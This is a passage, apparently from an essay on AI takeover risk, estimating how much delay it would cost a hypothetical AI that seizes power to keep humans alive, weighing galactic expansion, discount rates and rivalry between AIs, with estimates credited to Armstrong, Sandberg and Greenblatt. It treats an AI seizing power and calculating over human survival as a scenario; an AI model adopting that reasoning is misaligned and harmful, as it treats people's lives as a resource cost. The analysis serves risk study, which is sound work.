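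Once the swarm was complete, leaving the Earth its sunlight would hardly slow expansion to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output, used at one-third efficiency, could launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within their reach. Leaving the Earth its share would add about ten millionths of a second to the launch.

Giving people a growing share would take far more from the AI than any of these delays. If people received 1 percent of everything, a five-month delay would lose the AI one or two galaxies, but the share would eventually reach 200 million.

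A patient AI could therefore keep people alive from the start with little effect on its plans, and give them a comfortable life within several years. While most of its industry was still on Earth, the AI would find it hard to grow as fast as possible and keep the planet habitable. After the move into space, keeping Earth habitable would take only a tiny share of its resources, provided that it designed the swarm to allow for this.

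### An AI in a hurry

Delay matters far more if the AI cares about getting results soon. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 0.4 percent, about 250 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach during that month. Even the three-week delay from keeping people alive on today's energy supply would reduce that value by 0.3 percent.

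Greenblatt's estimates assume an AI much more patient than that. He warns that a small motive to spare people might not be enough if the AI considered a month's delay a loss of more than one part in a million. A discount rate of just over 0.001% a year would exceed that threshold.

Rivalry can have the same effect on an otherwise patient AI. If two equal AIs double their energy every year and one falls three weeks behind, its rival will have 4 percent more energy from then on. That lead could matter far more in a war between them than a quarter of a galaxy.

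An extremely impatient AI might value getting something next month only half as much as getting it now. A three-week delay would then reduce the value of what it wanted by nearly 40 percent. But Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, because much of the value would be gone by the time it had won. It would be more likely to accept a deal in which people gave it something immediately.
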